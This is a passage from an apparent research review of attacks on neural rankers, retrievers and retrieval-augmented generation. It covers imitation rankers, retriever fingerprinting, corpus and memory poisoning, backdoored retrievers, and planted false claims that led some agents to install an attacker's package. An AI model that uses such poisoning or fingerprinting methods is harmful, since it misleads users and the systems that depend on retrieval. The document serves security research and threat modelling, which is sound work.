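Some earlier training on ranking clearly helps, but the victim's own data is hardly better than public data from elsewhere. These figures come from 43 queries, or 430 top-ten places, so the 0.2-point gap for MiniLM amounts to about one document.

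The main attacks use the Natural Questions version of the imitation model, so their results do not depend on a leak. They should be classified as rank-only access with several thousand queries. The attacker knows more than the paper's term for this version, "out-of-domain", suggests, because the term describes only the first stage of training. In the second stage, the imitation model learns from MS MARCO queries and passages, the same kind of text that the victim trained on.

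The next table shows how well PAT's triggers transferred. The targets were the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries. "Itself" means the researchers tested the triggers on the imitation that produced them, which is a white-box attack.

| Triggers designed on | Tested on | Into top 100 (%) | Average boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of MiniLM | Itself | 25.8 | 485.7 |
| Imitation of MiniLM | MiniLM | 15.2 | 373.4 |
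| Imitation of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 6.0 | 268.5 |
| Imitation of BERT-Large | Itself | 22.0 | 471.5 |
| Imitation of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 21.6 | 417.3 |
| Imitation of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 19.4 | 316.2 |

Against MiniLM, triggers made with an imitation of MiniLM reached the top 100 more than twice as often as triggers made with the other imitation. Against BERT-Large, the share in the top 100 was nearly the same with either imitation, although the imitation of BERT-Large gave larger boosts. The paper's text reports 20.4% for the transfer to MiniLM, but that figure is for a variant without the fluency constraint. The full method achieved 15.2%.

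The researchers also designed triggers on a ranker trained on MS MARCO but not to imitate a victim. These triggers moved only 2.4% of the passages into MiniLM's top fifty, compared with 10.2% for triggers designed on an imitation of MiniLM. Querying the victim therefore helped PAT more than having part of its training data.

### Attacks that use a generic ranker

Training an imitation is slow and expensive, and the attacker has to repeat it whenever the victim changes. Bigdeli and colleagues call attacks that need an imitation *surrogate-aware*, and attacks that can use a generic ranker trained by somebody else on public data *surrogate-agnostic*. The second term is slightly confusing, because a generic ranker also takes the victim's place while the attacker designs the edit. The difference is whether the ranker learned from the victim's results.

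EMPRA needs less from its ranker than PAT does, since it doesn't use the ranker's gradients. It writes candidate sentences by moving the document's own sentences towards an anchor text, and the ranker scores the document with each candidate inserted. EMPRA then selects a candidate by combining that score with a measure of how well the sentence fits its surroundings. The attack is still not fully independent of the victim, because the anchor text can be the victim's top result for the query, which the attacker has to look up.

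Bigdeli and colleagues ran EMPRA against MiniLM with six different rankers to see how much the choice of ranker matters. They attacked 5,000 Easy-5 and 5,000 Hard-5 documents with each one. The table shows search quality as mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, multiplied by 100. MiniLM, the victim, scores 39.5.

| Base model | Learned from | Search quality | Easy-5 top 10 (%) | Hard-5 top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
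| BERT | Victim's results for 6,837 queries | 37.0 | 95.6 | 64.9 |
| BERT | Victim's results for 200 queries | 23.0 | 83.1 | 47.5 |
| MPNet | Natural Questions | 19.6 | 85.2 | 47.6 |
| DistilBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 16.6 | 84.4 | 45.4 |
| T5 | Community questions and sentence pairs | 18.9 | 82.5 | 46.0 |
| BERT | Natural Questions | 21.0 | 74.3 | 35.1 |

An imitation trained on 200 queries was no better than a good generic ranker. With 6,837 queries, the imitation beat the best generic ranker by about 10 points on the easy targets and 17 on the hard ones. The effect is steadier across the three BERT rows, where the Easy-5 rate rises from 74.3% with no victim queries to 83.1% and then 95.6%. But the Easy-5 rates of two generic rankers trained on Natural Questions differ by 11 points, so the choice of base model and training method can evidently matter as much as thousands of queries to the victim.

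Search quality is a poor guide to which ranker an attacker should use. Of the four generic rankers, the BERT model trained on Natural Questions is the best at search but the worst for the attack. Bigdeli and colleagues selected by search quality, so they used this model as the "best" generic ranker in their comparison with other attacks. In that comparison, EMPRA loses 21 points on the easy targets when it uses this model instead of the imitation ranker. With the MPNet ranker, the loss would have been half as large.

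The other attacks lost more. The next table shows their Easy-5 top-ten rates with the large imitation and with this weak generic ranker.

| Attack | With the imitation (%) | With the generic ranker (%) | Share of successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 30.6 | 2.7 | 91 |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3 | 43.4 | 47 |
| IDEM | 87.4 | 65.3 | 25 |
| EMPRA | 95.6 | 74.3 | 22 |

PAT and Brittle-BERT use gradients to choose each word of the trigger, while IDEM and EMPRA use the ranker only to select from sentences they have already generated. An attack that optimises every word against one model probably exploits more of that model's quirks, which other models don't share. The losses of PAT, Brittle-BERT and IDEM might also have been smaller with a different generic ranker, but the paper does not test this.

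Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that the advantage of an imitation does not justify building one when victims change often. That seems reasonable for the easy targets, but for the hard ones the imitation raised the top-ten rate from 47.6% to 64.9%, and an attacker with cheap query access might well find that worthwhile.

An attacker who is not concerned about stealth needs to know little about the ranker. Copying the query to the start of the document requires no ranker and brought 47.8% of the hard targets into the top ten. On both sets of targets, it did better than EMPRA with any of the four generic rankers. GPT-4, which received only the query and the document, brought 65.0% of the easy targets and 28.7% of the hard ones into the top ten. In these experiments, a generic ranker helped the attacker avoid an obvious copy of the query but did not produce higher ranks.

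### Transfer to rankers that the attacker never queried

In the EMPRA experiments, the MiniLM imitation kept its advantage over the weak generic ranker when the attack was tested on rankers it had never imitated. When the researchers tested the same documents on ELECTRA, another cross-encoder, 92.2% of the easy targets reached the top ten with the imitation and 69.3% with the generic ranker. On a third cross-encoder, DistilRoBERTa, the rates were 89.6% and 64.5%. These gaps of 23 and 25 points are slightly larger than the 21-point gap on MiniLM itself.

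The imitation must therefore have learned much that is not specific to MiniLM. All three victims were trained on MS MARCO, and the imitation probably learned what rankers trained on that collection have in common. If so, an attacker could get most of the same benefit from any public MS MARCO ranker, without querying the victim. The experiment doesn't test this, because the only two of its six rankers that had learned from MS MARCO queries learned from the victim's own results. PAT's triggers from an MS MARCO ranker performed weakly, which is some evidence against this, but PAT depends much more than EMPRA on the details of one model.

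Bigdeli and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of rankers in *Led to Mislead*. Their CRAFT attack used feedback only from MiniLM, and they tested the documents it produced on four other rankers. The table shows top-ten rates for the three conventional rankers and, for comparison, MiniLM.

| Victim | MS MARCO, Easy-5 (%) | MS MARCO, Hard-5 (%) | TREC 2019, Easy-5 (%) | TREC 2019, Hard-5 (%) |
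|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 | 56.9 |
| ELECTRA | 43.1 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1 | 23.5 | 72.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6 | 4.6 | 53.7 | 26.5 |

Transfer to the fourth, a language-model reranker, was similarly weak or weaker.

The attack loses little effectiveness on ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, which share MiniLM's training data and general design. It is much less effective on Qwen3-Embedding, an embedding retriever that the researchers did not train on MS MARCO. Qwen3-Embedding differs from MiniLM in both design and training, so the results don't establish which difference is responsible.

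The Hard-5 columns are better evidence than the Easy-5 columns, because many Easy-5 documents start much lower on other rankers, which by itself reduces their chance of reaching the top ten. Hard-5 documents were already at the bottom of MiniLM's list, so they can't start lower on another ranker. Even so, their top-ten rate on Qwen3-Embedding is only about a fifth of their MiniLM rate on MS MARCO, and less than half on TREC 2019.

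Bigdeli and colleagues say the transfer results confirm that CRAFT does not depend on knowledge of any specific architecture. This is true in that the attack works to some extent on every ranker they tried. But an attacker whose trial ranker resembles the victim does far better, so even a rough idea of the victim's design and training is valuable. CRAFT also doesn't always beat other attacks. On Qwen3-Embedding with the hard MS MARCO targets, AttChain brought 6.8% of the documents into the top ten, compared with CRAFT's 4.6%.

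### Identifying a hidden retriever

Search systems rarely reveal which embedding retriever they use, and in black-box threat models the attacker can't find out. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) show in *The TellTail of Embeddings* that attackers often can. Their method, TellTail, is a form of *fingerprinting*, which means identifying a hidden component from its behaviour. Security researchers have long used fingerprinting to recognise a computer's operating system from its network traffic. It also has honest uses, such as checking that a provider runs the model it advertises.

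TellTail's attacker starts with a list of candidate retrievers. If the system shows the passages it retrieves, the attacker sends it ordinary queries and saves the results as a small stand-in collection. The attacker then runs the same queries on this collection with each candidate and looks for the one whose results match the system's. Queries on a single topic should separate the candidates better than queries on unrelated topics, because most retrievers return the same passage when one is the obvious answer but order a dozen similar passages differently.

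A chatbot may show only its answer, not the passages it retrieved. The attacker then prepares queries for each candidate retriever, designed so that it will fetch passages on a chosen topic and other retrievers will not. If the chatbot's answer indicates that it received passages on that topic, that candidate is probably the one in use.

Garra and colleagues tested 53 retrievers, but the attacker had access to only 19 of them. If the hidden retriever is not among the candidates, the correct answer is "unknown".

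| What the system shows | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The full ranking | 100 |
| The top three passages, in no particular order | 94.3 |
| Only the generated answer | 92.5 |

These rates match 53, 50 and 49 correct results out of 53, which suggests that they cover all the retrievers. If so, the correct answer for 34 of them would be "unknown", and an attacker who always answered "unknown" would be right 64% of the time. The method would still be strong, because even if all four errors in the hardest setting were among the 19 candidates, the attacker would have named 15 of them correctly.

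The method also needs few queries, on the order of the number of candidates, so identifying one of 19 retrievers takes far fewer than the thousands needed for a good imitation. Garra and colleagues also demonstrated the method on OpenWebUI, a popular system for retrieval-augmented generation.

If an attacker correctly identifies the retriever and it is an open model, they can download it and compute gradients on an exact copy, which amounts to white-box access. If it is a commercial model, they can pay for access, obtain vectors for any query and document, and compute their scores. The assumption that an attacker has rank-only access may therefore hold only for their first few dozen queries.

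Keeping the model secret protects a system best when attacks transfer poorly between models, because the attacker needs to know which model to target. But poor transfer also helps the attacker identify a chatbot's retriever, using special queries that each succeed on one retriever and fail on the others. When attacks transfer well, as they do between cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, the attacker has less need to know which model the system uses. In both cases, a defender should not rely much on secrecy.

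Some systems will be harder to identify. TellTail recognises embedding retrievers, while most of the attacks in this section target the reranker that comes after them. A reranker also changes the order users see, and some systems rewrite queries before searching. A public retriever that a company has trained further on its own data may match none of the candidates. The attacker would then have to build an imitation or settle for a generic ranker.

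## What the attacker knows about queries and competing documents

An attacker who knows nothing about the ranker may still know exactly what the victim will ask it. That knowledge helps a great deal, because writing a document for one question is much easier than writing one for everything people might ask on a subject. The term "black-box" doesn't cover it, since the term describes only access to the model. Chen and colleagues list the assumptions behind twelve earlier attacks on retrieval-augmented generation. Four of them use neither the retriever's gradients nor its outputs, yet the black-box versions of PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, as well as PARADOX, need the user's exact query, and DIGA needs a set of queries on the topic.

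### Four levels of query knowledge

Let $D$ be the distribution of queries for which the attacker wants a document to appear, so that common queries count for more than rare ones. The attack's success over $D$ is the probability that the document ranks well for a query drawn from it:

$$\Pr_{q\sim D}\big[\mathrm{Rank}(q,d^{adv})\le k\big]$$

The table orders the usual assumptions about $D$ from strongest to weakest, for a shop that sells running shoes.

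| Level | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact query | The words the user will type | "best running shoes for flat feet" |
| Sample of queries | Real queries, but not the ones users will type next | An old log with 100 searches for running shoes |
| Topic | The subject, but no real queries | People will ask about running shoes |
| Nothing | Neither queries nor a subject | Somebody will ask something |

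At the top level, $D$ contains a single query. At the level below, the attacker has a sample of queries and has to hope that future queries resemble it. An attacker who knows only the topic can have a language model invent queries, so in practice knowing the topic may be almost as useful as having a sample.

Attackers rarely know nothing about the queries, because a payload usually implies a topic. Someone selling a fake cure for back pain knows roughly what buyers will search for. Attacks that need no knowledge of the queries mostly suit vandals, and Bigdeli and colleagues cite one that targets overall search quality.

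The breadth of $D$ can affect the attacker's success separately from how much the attacker knows. A sample of searches about one film series covers a small part of what people search for, while a sample from a general search log covers many topics. Success can therefore fall because the attacker knows less about the queries or because the attack targets a wider range of them.

### When the attacker knows the exact question

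In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker never consults the victim's retriever or language model, but knows every target question in advance and chooses the false answer. The paper is unusually clear about this, describing the setting as black-box with respect to the victim's components, "not as knowledge-free".

For each question, the attacker adds one document that presents the false answer as news. The document mentions the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and names institutions that supposedly agree. A language model then answers the question from this document alone, and the attacker revises the text if the model does not give the false answer.

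Lu and colleagues tested an attack limited to one document per question on four language models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. The models gave the false answer to 86–91% of the questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS MARCO. The best of four earlier attacks, under the same limit, did 0 to 11 percentage points worse.

These success rates come from small collections. For the main tests on Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million genuine documents, so the attacker's 100 documents made up almost half of the collection. They made up a third on HotpotQA and about 1% on MS MARCO. As one would expect, the success rate was lowest on MS MARCO, where the attacker's documents had the most competition, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the results as retrieval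 from the full collections.

### One document, ten wordings

Success on a known query is also weak evidence of success when people phrase the same need differently. Suppose a shop selling plumbing parts edits a page to rank for "how to fix a dripping tap". The table gives invented positions for the page, counted from one, for that wording and nine others, with each wording's share of searches.

| Wording | Share of searches (%) | Position before | Position after |
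|---|---|---|---|
| how to fix a dripping tap (known to the attacker) | 20 | 64 | 4 |
| fix dripping tap | 16 | 58 | 7 |
| dripping tap repair | 14 | 71 | 12 |
| how do I stop a tap dripping | 12 | 66 | 9 |
| tap won't stop dripping | 10 | 80 | 23 |
| leaking tap fix | 8 | 62 | 18 |
| kitchen tap leaks | 7 | 75 | 41 |
| faucet keeps dripping | 6 | 90 | 57 |
| replace tap washer | 4 | 49 | 52 |
| water comes out when the tap is off | 3 | 97 | 88 |

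When only the known wording is tested, the page's top-ten rate is 100%. Across all ten wordings, the page reaches the top ten for three, or 30%. Weighted by the number of searches, the rate is 20 + 16 + 12 = 48%. The weighted rate measures the page's actual exposure, and it is higher than the unweighted 30% here because the attacker picked a popular wording. With a rare one, it could easily have been below 30%.

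The loosest metric hides the problem because the page moves up for nine of the ten wordings. Testing on the known wording is also biased when the attacker tries several drafts and keeps the one that ranks best for that wording. Part of that draft's advantage is luck that won't carry over to other wordings. A fairer test excludes the known wording, which leaves two successes out of nine.

If most people search with the same three words, an attacker may need only one good position, in the results for that query. Questions to a chatbot are probably more varied, so the difference between ranking well for one wording and ranking well across all of them should matter more there.

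### GASLITE: from one query to a broad range

Ben-Tov and Sharif measure how an attack's success changes as the target grows from one query to almost any query. Their attack, GASLITE, has two goals. *Visibility* means that at least one of the attacker's passages reaches the top $k$ for a query drawn from $D$. *Informativeness* means that the passages carry the attacker's message. The attack never alters that message, so the experiments only need to measure visibility.

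The attacker has full access to the retriever's parameters but cannot read the collection, and so cannot compute what score would reach the top ten. GASLITE instead maximises the average similarity between its passage $p$ and a set $Q$ of sample queries. With $E$ for the retriever's vectors, this average simplifies:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(p)=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Big)\cdot E(p)$$

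The attacker can average the query vectors once and then search for text whose vector points in the same direction. To produce several passages, GASLITE groups the queries into clusters and writes one passage to match each cluster's average.

The formula also suggests why a broad target is difficult. If $n$ query vectors of length one were all at right angles to each other, their average would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them. That is 0.71 for two queries, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. Real queries are more similar than that, but the more they differ, the less closely a single passage can match all of them.

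Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three levels of knowledge on the MS MARCO passages:

- **"Knows All":** the attacker knows the exact query and adds one passage for it. The test used 50 queries.
- **"Knows What":** the attacker targets a concept, such as Harry Potter, mortgages or vaccines. The attacker sees half of the dataset's queries that contain the word, and the researchers test on the other half.
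- **"Knows (Almost) Nothing":** the attacker targets queries of every kind, using a sample of 25,000, and the researchers test on about 7,000 others.

When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE ranked its passage first for every query on all nine retrievers. The table shows how often at least one GASLITE passage reached the top ten at the other two levels of knowledge.

| Retriever | Similarity measure | Concept, 1 passage (%) | Concept, 10 passages (%) | Any query, 100 passages (%) |
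|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM (an embedding model) | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
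| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns understate the fall, because the attacker adds ten times as many passages for the broad target. With one passage, the broad attack reached the top ten for 0% of queries on most retrievers.

The attacker called "Knows Nothing" has 25,000 real queries from the same source as the test queries, so the name is misleading. The attacker who targets a concept has between 58 and 247 queries. The two levels differ mainly in how broad the target is, so the results don't measure how much an attacker loses by having no queries at all.

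A cruder attack, which copies queries into the attacker's passages, loses far more effectiveness when the attacker doesn't know the exact query. Passages that combined the exact query with the attacker's message reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. When the attacker had to target a concept and filled the passages with sample queries instead, the rate fell to about 1% on average.

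### Why retrievers differ so much

The choice of retriever can matter more than how much the attacker knows about the queries. One hundred passages aimed at any query worked better against Contriever than ten passages aimed at one concept worked against E5. Many earlier papers tested their attacks mainly on Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif consider unrepresentative, so those papers probably overstated the danger to other retrievers.

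The similarity measure is part of the explanation. A dot product grows with a vector's length as well as with how closely its direction matches the query's, so a passage with a very long vector can score well for many queries. Cosine similarity ignores length. But ANCE and one version of MPNet use dot products and resisted the concept attack better than Arctic and E5, which use cosine, so the measure cannot fully explain the difference. The researchers also found that attacks tend to succeed more often on retrievers that give even random pairs of texts a high similarity. Both findings are correlations across nine models and do not establish a cause.

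To find out what limits the broad attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an ideal attacker who could place a vector exactly at the average of each cluster, without having to find text that produces it. On MiniLM, this attacker would reach the top ten for 1.3% of queries, compared with GASLITE's 0.9%. On E5, the ideal attacker would reach it for 47.1%, compared with GASLITE's 9.5%. A hundred cluster averages therefore cover MiniLM's queries badly whatever text the attacker writes, while on E5 a better method of finding text could make the attack several times as effective.

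### When future queries differ from the sample

The concept results depend only partly on test queries resembling the sample. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on the 30% of queries least similar to anything the attacker had seen. The top-ten rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries.

They also replaced the real sample with about 250 queries per concept written by a language model. These sometimes worked about as well, although the prompt included three example queries, so the attacker still had a little real data. In another test, passages written for MS MARCO queries reached the top ten for some queries from other datasets, and did especially well on specialised collections about science and finance. An attacker can apparently use a broad sample to target queries they have never seen.

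### MIRAGE: guessing the queries

MIRAGE, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses no real queries and adds a single document. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's retriever, language model or collection. The attacker wants to maximise the joint success rate from section two, averaged over $Q(f)$, the unknown distribution of questions people might ask about a fact $f$.

The attacker cannot sample from $Q(f)$, so MIRAGE generates substitute queries. It starts from a genuine document that states the fact. A language model describes six kinds of searcher, including a novice, a critic and an expert, and writes three questions for each. The attack then rewrites the document around the false claim and works one question from each kind of searcher into the prose. Finally, it revises the draft repeatedly, using the attacker's own retriever and language model to estimate whether a system would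 find the document and accept its claim.

The test question comes from the original dataset, and the attacker never sees it. The table shows how often the victim both retrieved the document among its top five and gave the false answer, calculated as before by multiplying the two published rates. The version of PoisonedRAG shown here also had no access to the test question. In the one-fact tests, it used the same guessed questions as MIRAGE but simply added them to the document.

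| Texts | Task | MIRAGE (%) | PoisonedRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | One fact | 59.3 | 39.2 |
| Finance | One fact | 95.5 | 83.3 |
| World events | One fact | 74.8 | 54.3 |
| Biomedical | Many facts | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| Finance | Many facts | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| World events | Many facts | 15.7 | 11.8 |

In the one-fact tests, the attacker knows the topic of the query precisely, because the question is about the fact that the attacker chose to falsify. Chen and colleagues say that their attacker has no knowledge of queries even at the level of topics, by which they mean that the attacker has no list of queries or query categories. The attacker in these tests has to anticipate only how the user will phrase the question, which is easier than anticipating which fact the user will ask about. When the questions could concern any of a document's facts, success fell below 20% on all three sets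 of texts.

Much of the attack's success evidently comes from writing about the right fact, and only part from the imagined searchers. On the biomedical texts, a minimal version of the attack got its document into the top five in 47.2% of trials. Adding the six kinds of searcher to a nearly complete version raised retrieval from 74.2% to 80.3%.

Chen and colleagues also tested a possible defence, having a language model paraphrase each test question. MIRAGE's combined success on the biomedical texts fell only from 59.3% to 55.8%, which is good evidence that its documents do not depend on one phrasing. But MIRAGE never knew the original wording, so changing it could hardly defeat the attack. The test therefore does not show how well paraphrasing would work against attackers who know the wording.

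### What the attacker can read of the competition

Whether a document reaches the top $k$ depends on the documents it competes with. If $\tau_k(q)$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other documents, the attacker needs:

$$f(q,d^{adv})>\tau_k(q)$$

In the five-document example from the first section, document E needs a score above 7.4 to take second place alone. If B and C were not in the collection, a score just above 5.0 would be enough. An attacker who can read the competing documents can estimate this threshold and stop editing once the document passes it, which leaves fewer changes for a filter to detect. An attacker who can't read any of them has to push the score as high as possible.

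Attackers differ widely in what they can read. On a public search engine, anyone who knows the query can type it and read the top results. An attacker who does not know the query does not know which documents theirs will compete with. Outsiders may be unable to read any of a company's internal collection, but they might still get a document into it, for example by sending a letter to customer service.

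Several attacks on rerankers, including AttChain and CRAFT, use the top results for the exact query. These attackers know nothing about the ranker's internals, but they know which texts it currently ranks highest.

The value of knowing the competing documents depends on what else the attacker has. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an attacker who used a language model to summarise the top results for the sample queries and added the summaries to the message. These passages reached the top ten for 2% of new mortgage queries and 18% of new Harry Potter queries. GASLITE reached 72% and 81% without using any documents from the collection. Starting its search from passages that correctly answered the queries did not help either, giving 54.0%, compared with 54.8% when it started from generated text. For an attacker with gradients and sample queries, knowing the competing documents seems to add almost nothing.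 It may well matter more to attackers without gradients, because the top results are their best available evidence of what the ranker favours.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested GASLITE against direct competition by inventing a phone brand and adding 200 passages promoting rival brands to the MS MARCO collection. Ten optimised passages put the invented brand in the top ten for 76.2% of new phone queries, while ten copies of its plain advertisement never reached the top ten. However, nobody had optimised the rival passages for the retriever. If sellers used the same attack against each other, they would all need a higher score to reach the top ten.

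The number of competitors matters too. In a test on the chat system OpenWebUI, the researchers hid ten of their Harry Potter passages in the text of the seven novels and asked 20 questions about Potter. The system retrieved at least one of the attacker's passages in its top three for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers portrayed him negatively. With the same retriever, MiniLM, ten passages had reached the top ten for only 37.9% of concept queries in the MS MARCO tests. The novels contain far fewer passages than MS MARCO, which probably explains part of the difference. The questions were also directly about Potter's character, the subject of the attacker's message.

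In retrieval-augmented generation, the attacker's document competes a second time when the language model compares the retrieved passages. MIRAGE prepares for this by giving its own language model each draft alongside the genuine document and checking which one the model accepts. In the main experiments, the attacker therefore has a copy of what is probably the strongest competitor, even though the threat model treats the collection as unknown. An attacker could realistically have a copy of a published medical guideline, but not of a confidential report. ToxicRAG needs no such copy. It prompts a language model for the accepted answer and writes a document that declares this answer out of date, so it can contradict competing documents the attacker has never read.

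## What the attacker can change

An attacker's *capability* is what they can do to a search system, and their *knowledge* is what they can find out about it. An attacker can have one without the other. A former employee may have a copy of a company's ranker but no way to add text to the collection it searches, while a shop owner may edit a page daily without knowing anything about the ranker.

Published threat models sometimes mix what the attacker knows with what the attacker can change. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, lists "insert-only" access under the attacker's knowledge. The term means that the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot read or delete existing ones, and only the limit on reading concerns knowledge. The survey also defines white-box access to include the ability to modify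 the model. Anyone who downloads an open retriever can retrain their own copy, but this does not change the copy that a search company runs. Ben-Tov and Sharif explicitly separate knowledge from the ability to make changes. Their attacker can read the retriever's parameters but cannot change them.

### Editing a page and inserting new ones

Bigdeli and colleagues consider an attacker who edits one page. They point out that this requires no special privileges, because every website owner can do it. GASLITE instead adds new passages to the collection.

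The terms for these two powers are easy to confuse. Bigdeli and colleagues use "insertion-only" to mean adding text inside a document without changing the original words, while Tran and colleagues use "insert-only" to mean adding whole documents to a collection.

An attacker who edits one page can occupy at most one place in the results, whereas an attacker who inserts ten pages could fill the first page of results. But an existing page may have advantages that a new page lacks, such as links from other sites and a reputation. The experiments don't capture these advantages, because their rankers score only the text.

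### Powers that are usually excluded

In Bigdeli and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot change the ranker, other documents or users' queries. Attack results would mean little without these limits, because an attacker who could delete the top ten documents would have little need to write any text.

Whether the exclusions are realistic depends on the system. On an open wiki, anyone can edit or delete other people's text. Tran and colleagues describe attacks that use the other two powers. In TrojanRAG, the attacker trains a retriever to fetch the attacker's documents when a query contains a trigger. A victim might download and install this retriever for free. In AIP, the attacker pairs inserted documents with an instruction prompt that contains a rare phrase, and so shapes the queries of anyone who uses the prompt.

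Some systems also let outsiders add documents without editing rights. Tran and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack on software agents that save records of past interactions and retrieve them later. The attacker only sends queries, and the agent stores the harmful records. A threat model for such an agent must treat sending queries as a way to add documents.

### Read, write, invoke and trust

A recent paper on software agents describes its attacker unusually clearly. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, study agents that choose between competing products or software packages for a user. The attacker publishes one of the packages and adds a sentence to its description that falsely says a rival package is no longer developed. The description of the attacker has four parts, plus a list of what lies outside their control:

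- **Read:** the whole public catalogue, including rivals' entries.
- **Write:** free text in the attacker's own entry and nowhere else.
- **Invoke:** nothing. The attacker never contacts the agent, the user or the platform except to publish, and controls no timing.
- **Trust:** the attacker is a lawful participant with a genuine account, and the entry passes every integrity check.

The attacker cannot control the rival's entry, the order of retrieval, the model, the prompt or the user. The attacker also cannot change the structured fields of any entry, such as the date of the last release. The restriction on dates is stricter than reality, because a real publisher could release a trivial update to look more active.

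The next table applies the same description to two ranking attacks.

| | Agentic selection | CRAFT | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The whole catalogue | The top five results for the query | The retriever's parameters and sample queries, but not the collection |
| Write | Text in one's own entry | Added text in one existing document | New passages, up to a fixed number |
| Invoke | Nothing | Repeated queries to the ranker | Nothing on the victim's system |
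| Trust | Lawful publisher | Ordinary page owner | Anyone whose text the collection accepts |

The "trust" entry matters because many defences check for forged or intrusive text, and this attacker's text is neither. When Louck and colleagues attached a valid digital signature to the attacker's package, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, compared with all 72 without one. In half of its replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the false claim, although a signature shows only who published the package.

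The agents respond very differently to the same text. When they had to install a package rather than name one, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 trials, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. An attacker's capabilities alone therefore don't predict how much damage it can do. According to Louck and colleagues, an attack can also work only if the claim reaches the text the agent reads and bears on the criterion the agent uses to decide. In their tests, the agent was already given both entries, so the attacker did not first have to win a place in a ranked list.

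Louck and colleagues compare their attacker with the one in ToolHijacker, an earlier attack on agents that choose tools. The ToolHijacker attacker is stronger in most respects because it can optimise text against a retriever, but it cannot read the other entries. They conclude that it cannot make claims about competitors. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since anyone can name a famous rival without reading its entry, but the attacker could not easily check whether the rival's entry contradicts the claim.

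### How large is a small budget?

An attacker's *perturbation budget* limits how many documents they can insert. Ben-Tov and Sharif give one passage per 100,000 in the collection as an example of a small budget. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, so this budget allows 88. They used ten passages for each concept, or about one in 880,000, and 100 for queries of every kind, or about one in 88,000.

Such shares understate the attack, because most of the 8.8 million passages are irrelevant to any given query. Ten passages about Harry Potter compete mainly with other passages about Harry Potter, and the results page has only ten places, however large the collection. With ten passages per concept, GASLITE got at least one into the top 100 for nearly every test query on all nine retrievers, although its top-ten rates varied widely. A place in the top 100 would be enough to reach the reranker in a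 system that passes it 100 candidates.

Adding passages also takes more computing time. GASLITE needs roughly 3,200 seconds on one graphics card to write a passage, so 88 passages would take about 78 hours. The attacker must also decide which queries each passage should target. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that finding the best set of passages of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. GASLITE groups similar queries, which is fast but may waste some of the passages.

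For an attacker who edits a page, the budget is the amount of text they can change. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that allowing only insertions bounds the perturbation by design. This rule preserves the original words but doesn't limit how many the attacker adds, so it would allow a thousand-word essay in front of a sixty-word advertisement.

A limit on length can be a number of tokens or a share of the document. The table shows the difference for a 20-token sentence added to texts of three lengths. It reuses the perplexities from the earlier example, 40 for the original text and 200 for the added sentence.

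| Original length (tokens) | New sentence as share of the altered text (%) | Perplexity of the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| 600 | 3.2 | 42.1 |
| 6,000 | 0.3 | 40.2 |

In the short passage, the sentence is a quarter of the ranker's input, and a filter could detect the jump in perplexity. In the long page, it barely changes the average perplexity, but it would probably also have less effect on the page's score. This trade-off can disappear if the system splits long pages into passages and ranks each page by its best one. The sentence then makes up a large part of one passage, while a filter applied to the full page still measures only a tiny change. The MS MARCO experiments use short passages, so they don't show how well one sentence works in a long page scored as a whole.

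### Where the new text goes

A page's owner can insert a new sentence anywhere in it, while someone who writes a comment or product review can usually add text only below the existing text. This difference might matter a great deal, because Bigdeli and colleagues report much higher success when the new sentence comes first. They built their training data by trying the new sentence at every sentence boundary in each document and keeping the best result.

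| Best position for the new sentence | Easy-5 documents | Easy-5 top 10 (%) | Hard-5 documents | Hard-5 top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,134 | 72.9 | 3,281 | 34.5 |
| First boundary after the start | 961 | 54.4 | 854 | 25.3 |
| Second | 371 | 44.5 | 341 | 14.1 |
| Third | 163 | 33.1 | 142 | 7.7 |
| Fourth or later | 371 | 22.4 | 382 | 12.8 |

Each row contains different documents, those for which that position worked best, so the difference between 72.9% at the start and 22.4% at the fourth boundary does not measure the effect of moving a sentence. For the 371 Easy-5 documents in the last row, a sentence at the start did no better than one placed later, so it would have brought at most 22.4% of them into the top ten. These documents were hard to promote from any position, and they were probably longer too, since a passage with only two or three sentences has no fourth boundary.

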